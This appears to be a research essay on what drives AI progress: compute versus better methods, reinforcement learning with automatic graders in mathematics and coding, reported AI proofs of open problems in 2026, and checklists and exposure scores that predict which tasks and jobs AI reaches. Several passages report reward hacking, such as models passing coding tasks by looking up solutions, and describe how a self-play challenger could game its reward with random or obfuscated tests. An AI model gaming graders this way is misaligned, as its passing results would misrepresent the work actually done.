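Suppose A and T both rise from 1 to 100. Capability rises 10,000-fold under either formula. Under the first, methods and compute each contribute a factor of 100, whichever comes first. Under the second, the order matters:

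| Order of changes | Gain from compute | Gain from methods |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 100 | 100 |
| Methods first | 10,000 | none |

On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is 50% if the improvements are counted in one order and 100% in the other. Averaging the two gives 75%, but averaging is again only a convention. The order also matters for chess programs, though less, because Stockfish loses much of its lead on old computers. The nearly equal split for image recognition also depends on a formula in which better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

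If developers had kept the LSTM, matching a typical notable model of 2023 would have taken several hundred times more compute, if the fitted lines hold. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that if developers had kept compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain from better methods between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Both estimates include the extra lead that Transformers gained as compute grew, so adding the loss from keeping the old method to the loss from keeping the old amount of compute would count that lead twice.

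## Mathematics and programming: rewards a machine can check

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, including the mistakes people make. Since 2024, developers have added a long second stage, in which models practise on problems and a program checks the results. Mathematics and programming came first because their results are easy to check. In about five years, AI has gone from struggling with school mathematics exercises to solving famous research problems in the field.

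### How the training works

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI in 2026 about the practice material that laboratories use. A typical round of training goes like this:

1. The developer gives the model a task that has an automatic grader, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer.
2. The model makes several attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
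3. The grader scores each attempt, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average score. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
5. Training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the scores in step 4 are zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, 73% in 64 and 92% in 128. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

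Developers use three main kinds of exact check. The strictest uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a known answer | The final answer is right | The reasoning |
| Test suite for a program | The program works in the tested cases | Untested cases and poor design |
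| Lean | The proof follows from the axioms | The translation of the problem into Lean |

Passing a machine check is like winning a game of Go: the reward comes at the end, without human judgment and without showing which steps mattered. But one side wins every game of Go, even when both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof, so it would almost never earn a reward. This kind of training therefore works only on a model that pretraining has already made fairly capable.

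Go programs also create their own practice material by playing. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on checkable answers needs many questions with correct answers, which take people a lot of work to prepare.

Graders can also have loopholes. Models have passed programming tasks by looking up the solution or finding a later version of the code where the bug was already fixed. Developers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as a top requirement for practice material.

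### From school problems to open problems

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math* that AI systems still struggled with simple primary-school word problems in 2021. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Their score was worth a silver medal, one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, which was enough for gold.

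Scores on FrontierMath, whose problems have checkable answers, give a more continuous record. The first three scores below come from Epoch AI, and the last comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the table also gives log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which do not flatten near the top.

| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
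|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, before OpenAI's o3 | 2% | −3.9 |
| After o3 | 24% | −1.2 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 |

By this measure, o3 alone gained almost as much as all models together did in the first nine months of 2026, while the rest of 2025 added little. The comparison is rough because the models used different amounts of test-time compute, but it suggests that progress came more in bursts than steadily.

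Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, a score that models passed a year early. He says he did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. But in an earlier survey that Epoch AI reports, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right.

Forecasters expected AI to take much longer to solve open problems. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In an early 2026 interview for Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, the mathematician Daniel Litt described models' ideas for deep open problems as "almost always sort of nonsense".

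That September, an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, by proving that the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had tried. Leech and colleagues report that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

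Lean let people trust these results unusually quickly. The Riemann proof has about 17 million lines of code, far too many for anyone to read, yet two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the next day. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but this is much easier than checking the proof. For example, one of OpenAI's October results, which excludes part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis could have failed, has a formal statement nine lines long. About 42% of the October problems came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days of the release.

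AI has also improved at programming faster than Todd expected. He forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and models did so in April.

### What each cause contributed

The best estimate of how much the new training helped comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). It used the relationship between pretraining compute and test scores to calculate that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. If developers increase training compute fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

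That figure includes the effect of test-time compute, because o1 also reasons for longer before it answers. The effects of training and longer reasoning are hard to separate, since the training teaches a model to use the extra time well. The estimate also covers only early models and subjects where long reasoning is especially useful.

Evidence from timing is weaker. On Epoch AI's general index, the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI didn't release o1 until late 2024, so either the estimated date is several months too early or something else started the speedup.

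OpenAI's results on open problems used very different amounts of test-time compute. For the Navier–Stokes problem, about 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is up to 880,000 agent-hours. The average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT's Pro service, as OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports, and most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model came from the same internal project, so an already trained model could solve hundreds of open problems without exceptional test-time compute.

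The three-hour figure excludes failed attempts. If all 4,000 problems took about that long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of compute for each of the 372 problems in the release. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of three hours at $100 to $1,000, so each released problem would have cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap compared with the years of work mathematicians had put into many of these problems.

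Spending on practice material has grown quickly. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website for models to practise on costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on such material over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Mechanize, a company in the field, estimates that laboratories spend about $2,400 on compute for each task, so training on all of them would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion.

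Compute therefore costs more than the tasks. Most spending on tasks depends on having a reliable grader, so money and checkable answers are not separate causes here. Customer demand also matters. Coding is a large market, while one interviewee thought spending on mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and another said that skill in mathematics transfers less well to other work. A surge in spending on mathematics tasks is therefore a poor explanation for the breakthroughs of 2026, although laboratories may have spent a lot of compute on mathematics.

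Attention did affect which problems were solved first. According to OpenAI's own account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company started its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. By then, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with AI tools for almost a year and had made a breakthrough in August.

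### New skills or sharper old ones

Reinforcement can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally, so the training might just make existing skills more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had hundreds of attempts at each problem.

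The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success in a single attempt. If the original model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, it will solve about 99% of them within 256 attempts. A trained model that always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest does much better than the original with one attempt, but worse with 256. Training can have this effect if it makes a model repeat its most common methods and stop using unusual ones that sometimes work.

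One reply is that hundreds of attempts can produce a correct number by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also sound, and the trained models kept their lead. Another is that the tested models had too little training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer on more varied problems, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. Barber and Denain explain that practice on easier tasks can help a model learn to solve harder ones, so laboratories may include some tasks that the model initially never solves.

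The distinction between sharpening an existing skill and adding a new one also matters less for long pieces of work. Suppose a proof has 100 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Training that only sharpens an existing skill can therefore let the model prove theorems that it could not prove in practice before.

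The 2026 results are evidence against the strong version of the objection, that such training adds nothing of practical value. They don't show how much of the ability came from pretraining, because OpenAI has not published the same model's scores from before reinforcement learning.

### Why self-play is harder here

If a model could write its own problems, developers would no longer need to buy them. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, tried this with programming. One model plays two roles:

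1. As the challenger, it takes a working program, removes or changes some of the code, and weakens the tests so that they no longer detect the damage.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the original tests passed before the change and that some of them fail after it.
3. As the solver, the model sees the damaged program and the tests that the challenger had weakened, restored to full strength. It makes eight attempts at a repair.
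4. The solver earns +1 for a repair that passes all the tests and −1 otherwise.
5. The challenger earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. If all or none succeed it earns −0.8, and if the bug fails the automatic checks it earns −1.

After this training, the share of problems the model solved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, and by 7.8 points on a harder set. The model also did better than a copy trained on bug descriptions and tests prepared by people. The gains are well above the typical measurement error of about two points.

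In the same paper, Wei and colleagues explain why more of this training might not keep helping. In Go, a player can gain only by playing better, and the opponent has to improve in response. The challenger in the programming game earns most when the solver succeeds at a particular rate. If the solver's chance of success is p, the challenger's expected reward for a valid bug works out to

1 − 1.8 × (p + (1 − p)⁸)

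This is highest when p is about 26%, close to the figure of about 20% that Wei and colleagues give. A clever challenger can reach that rate with problems that teach the solver nothing. For example, it could write a test that passes at random 26% of the time. If the rules forbid random tests, it could calculate a number from the text of the solver's code and use that to decide the result. If it cannot change the tests at all, it could hide a random failure in the program and then scramble the code so thoroughly that nobody could find it.

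The challenger could also stick to one narrow kind of problem. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the challenger can keep adding digits until the solver's success rate reaches the target. The solver would then get a little better at multiplication and at nothing else.

Wei and colleagues did not observe these strategies in their experiments, which lasted 150 training steps. The part of the reward that depends on difficulty had hardly any effect, perhaps because a success rate from eight attempts is noisy. They found that a challenger with no guidance produced trivial one-line bugs, which taught the solver less. They advise basing the problems on a wide range of real programs and stopping the challenger from moving far from its instructions. Self-play of this kind therefore still depends on programs and tests that people wrote.

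Lu and colleagues ran into a simpler form of cheating when they trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. The challenger starts from a known answer and writes a question about it, so it can always defeat the solver by writing a question that doesn't match the answer. To prevent this, they keep a question only if the solver can answer it correctly when given all the documents the challenger found.

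### Work that is hard to check

If checkable answers are an important cause, AI should progress more slowly where work is hard to check. The researcher Jason Wei has stated this as a general rule. In mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether it is clear. One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations are hard to compute, and has a Lean certificate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help, according to her husband in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases. Programming has a similar gap, since a clumsy design can pass the same tests as an elegant one.

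Whole office tasks are often harder to check than a proof or a contest answer. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, none of six models met the standard expected of an employee, even though the best models were by then close to the maximum score on FrontierMath.

These comparisons fit the explanation without proving it. Laboratories bought practice tasks for mathematics and programming before they bought many for office work, so models may have had less training in office work. Developers are trying to extend the method by having a language model grade work against a written list of criteria, though such graders are easier to fool than Lean. Will Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, proposes judging results afterwards on tasks where people can recognise success but cannot define it in advance. Using the new graders on hard-to-check work would also test the explanation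 better. If it is right, skill should improve fastest where those graders are most reliable.

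## Rubrics that predict which tasks machines will learn

If AI masters checkable work first, a task's features should predict how well a machine will learn it. Several researchers have turned this idea into checklists, some for choosing research projects and others for scoring every job in the economy. The older checklists can now be compared with what AI has learned since.

### Eight criteria from 2017

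Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, listed eight features of a task that suits machine learning:

1. It turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, such as a photograph into the name of a dog breed.
2. Large digital datasets of such pairs exist, or people can create them.
3. It gives clear feedback on goals that people can define and measure.
4. It needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on varied background knowledge or common sense.
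5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
6. Some errors are acceptable, and the answer need not be provably correct or the best possible.
7. What the system has to learn does not change quickly.
8. It needs no special dexterity, physical skill or mobility.

The list describes the dominant method of 2017, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell expected other methods to suit other tasks. They exempted chess and Go from the condition about reasoning because a computer can simulate these games quickly and perfectly, which lets it label millions of examples by itself.

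### Scoring every job

*What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) expanded the criteria into 23 statements and applied them to O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. Workers on CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average is the score for "suitability for machine learning" (SML). Ten people scored each activity, according to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*.

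They rated 2,069 work activities, many of which occur in several occupations. These ratings supplied the scores for 18,156 tasks in 964 occupations.

| | Lowest | Middle half | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2.38 | 3.25 to 3.68 | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Occupations | 2.78 | 3.40 to 3.50 | 3.90 | 0.11 |

Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest and massage therapists lowest, but half of all occupations scored within a tenth of a point of each other. An average occupation has about 19 tasks, so sorting tasks into occupations at random would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 0.07 in occupations' average scores. The scores distinguish tasks much better than occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected machine learning to change the mix of tasks in most jobs but fully automate few of them.

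Averaging can also hide a fatal weakness. A task with the top mark on 22 statements and the bottom mark on one would score 4.83, higher than any real task, even if the bottom mark were on the statement about having data. The team tried stricter yes-or-no combinations in a companion paper.

### Two shorter lists

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis gave three conditions for a problem suited to AI: an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. In an interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), he added that AI might learn the simulator too, and that DeepMind also looks for problems whose solution would have a large impact.

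Requiring a large search space limits the rubric to problems where trying every possibility is hopeless but a learned model can narrow the search. A typical protein, for example, has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes.

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, relies on a single condition. Wei's rule is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability has five components:

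- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed

Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests, can make a task easier to verify. But nobody can quickly check whether a new diet is healthy, because any benefits take years to appear.

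Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and nearly all of them were easy to verify. But as Wei notes, hard-to-verify benchmarks are unlikely to become popular, so there are few to compare against. The rule also predicts timing poorly. The winner of a Go game was as easy to determine in 1990 as in 2017, but programs still took over 30 years to cross the human range. And the prediction is hard to refute because it covers only "solvable" tasks, and anyone can call an unsolved task impossible.

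### The 2017 criteria against later events

AI has most clearly overturned the condition about long reasoning, by reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The exemption for chess and Go was a better guide than the condition itself, because Lean checks a proof as exactly as the rules decide a chess game. But mathematics also needs background knowledge, which chess does not, and pretraining supplied it.

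Lean also removed much of the need to tolerate errors in proofs. A model can make thousands of wrong attempts at a proof if Lean rejects them before anyone relies on them. A self-driving car's mistakes take effect at once, so the requirement that a task tolerate errors still applied to driving.

The condition about explanations has weakened. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell noted that networks could diagnose some diseases as well as doctors but were poor at explaining their diagnoses. Reasoning models now write out their working, and a Lean proof justifies every step. But these proofs can be hard to read, and a model's written reasons may not describe the calculation that produced its answer.

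Image recognition and protein structure prediction met the conditions about inputs, data and feedback as written. Predicting the next word meets them too, but someone checking in 2017 whether legal work had a large set of labelled examples would have missed the relevant data, which was ordinary text.

Physical skill has remained an obstacle, although the drone Swift beat champion pilots on a fixed course. The successes leave the condition about change largely untested, because the rules of chess and the physics of proteins do not change.

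### Four tasks scored

The first eight rows below score four tasks as an informed person might have scored them in late 2017. Every mark is a judgement, with 1 for meeting a condition, ½ for partly meeting it and 0 for failing it. The last two rows apply the shorter lists using later knowledge, on the assumption that Lean checks the mathematics.

| | Chess | Protein structure | Driving | Olympiad mathematics |
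|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear inputs and outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Large datasets | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Clear feedback | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| No long reasoning | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| No explanation needed | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Errors acceptable | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Little change over time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No physical skill | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| **2017 criteria, out of 8** | 8 | 7½ | 5 | 4 |
| **Hassabis's conditions, out of 3** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
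| **Wei's components, out of 5** | 4½ | 5 | 1½ | 4½ |

Chess gets full marks for reasoning only because of the exemption. Protein structure loses half a mark because laboratories need predictions accurate to about the width of an atom. Driving gets full marks for inputs and outputs because Brynjolfsson and Mitchell used turning a car's sensor data into steering as an example of something a machine could learn. Driving does badly on Wei's list because nobody can quickly check that a car is safe.

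The 2017 criteria correctly ranked protein structure far ahead of driving, and AlphaFold 2 succeeded at it three years later. But they ranked mathematics last, and raising its two half marks to full marks would only bring it level with driving. The shorter lists rate mathematics correctly, but Hassabis and Wei published them after DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level at the olympiad. Chess scores highly on every list even though machines took about 49 years to cross the human range, so a high score does not mean progress will be fast.

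Some conditions are also hard to judge beforehand. Hassabis described the roughly 150,000 known protein structures as "just about enough data", but OpenFold later did almost as well with 10,000. The amount of data needed depends on the method, which nobody had invented when DeepMind chose the problem.

### From suitability to exposure

Newer scores focus on language models. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counted a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. It counted a task as exposed through software if the model could save that much time only with additional tools built on it. Human raters judged 14% of the tasks in an average occupation to be directly exposed, and 46% to be exposed either directly or through software. Exposure does not show whether AI will replace workers or help them,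 or whether anyone will use it.

GPT-4, the researchers, and people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models rated the tasks. People and GPT-4 agreed on direct exposure for 81% of tasks, but each called only about 15% of tasks directly exposed, so they would have agreed on 75% by chance. Their ratings correlated much more strongly on whether a task was exposed at all (0.65) than on whether it was directly exposed (0.22).

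Suitability and exposure can differ greatly. Animal scientists had the second-lowest SML score of any occupation in 2018, but the human raters in 2023 put them among the five most exposed. This may be partly because technology improved and partly because halving the time a person needs for a task is an easier standard to meet than learning the task.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) also measures what AI could do. In the November 2026 version, three language models rated 99,157 small pieces of work against four stages of AI. The score combines how much time AI could save, how much of the work it could finish alone, and how much of the work gives people no lasting advantage. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average occupation's score rose from 12 for machine learning before ChatGPT to 27 for chatbots, 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents.

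Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), of Anthropic, measure use instead. Their "observed exposure" counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person. In computer and mathematics jobs, 94% of tasks were rated feasible, but this measure covered only 33%. The gap could reflect slow adoption or tasks that models still do badly. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) adds that such scores depend on which occupations a platform's users come from.

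### Checks against adoption

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) tested three older scores on job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. If a score identifies work that AI can do, employers with a lot of that work should start hiring AI specialists. That pattern appeared for a score that links fields of AI, such as image recognition, to the abilities each job requires. Employers one standard deviation higher on it increased their AI vacancies by 9 to 17% more, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. For SML, the estimates ranged from 4% more to 3% less, and both ends were statistically significant.

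That result counts against SML but isn't decisive. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that SML is more forward-looking than the other scores, so hiring before 2018 may have been too early to test it. Hiring AI specialists is also only an indirect sign that machines can do the work.

Dominski and colleagues compared scores with a survey of American workers conducted from August 2025 to May 2026. The survey covered 141 occupations with at least 20 respondents each.

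| Score | Correlation with reported use of generative AI |
|---|---|
| Machine learning before ChatGPT | −0.01 |
| Chatbots | 0.40 |
| Reasoning models | 0.57 |
| Agents | 0.57 |
| Increase from the earliest stage to agents | 0.71 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, either kind of exposure | 0.73 |

The last row is the best evidence that exposure scores can predict anything. Eloundou and colleagues published their ratings two years before the survey began, and the ratings explain just over half of the variation in use. The first row suggests that even a perfect score for the technology of 2017 would not have predicted who uses AI now. But the score in that row is not the SML score itself, and language models produced it with hindsight.

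*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) reports a weaker link, a correlation of 0.28 between a combined exposure score and AI use in 2024 across 333 occupations. Many of these occupations probably had few respondents, which would lower the correlation, and fewer people used AI then.

Exposure scores may also partly measure whether people work with computers. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that the link between exposure and reported AI use shrank by about a third after controlling for workers' use of other technology. The remaining link suggests that the scores also contain information specific to AI.

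In Anthropic's data, only 3% of observed Claude use was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had originally rated as unexposed, although these made up about half of all tasks. Observed exposure would be circular evidence for these ratings, because its formula includes them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the same objection to treating a mixed score as independent evidence of adoption.

### Old scores and hindsight

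Raters judge tasks by the systems they know, so the human ratings collected by Eloundou and colleagues describe the models of early 2023. Anthropic still used these ratings in 2026. The raters knew language models well but mostly lacked experience of the jobs they were rating.

The level of a score goes out of date quickly. In Dominski and colleagues' ratings, the share of tasks scoring 50 or more rose from 8% for chatbots to 41% for agents, and the first products of these two stages came out only two and a half years apart. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) therefore recommends basing scores on outside evidence and rechecking them regularly.

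Rankings of occupations seem to stay accurate longer than estimates of how exposed each one is. The 2023 ratings predicted AI use in 2025 and 2026 better than the newer score for agents did. The three language models that Dominski and colleagues used also produced almost identical rankings of occupations but different estimates of their exposure. An old score may therefore still show which jobs AI will reach first, but not how much of their work AI can do.

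Hindsight is a greater problem for the short lists. Hassabis drew his conditions partly from AlphaGo and AlphaFold, so those successes cannot test them. Wei did forecast that, within a few years, AI would solve any solvable problem that has all five components. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this forecast, but a fair test also requires listing hard-to-verify tasks in advance, because the rule is wrong if AI learns those just as quickly.
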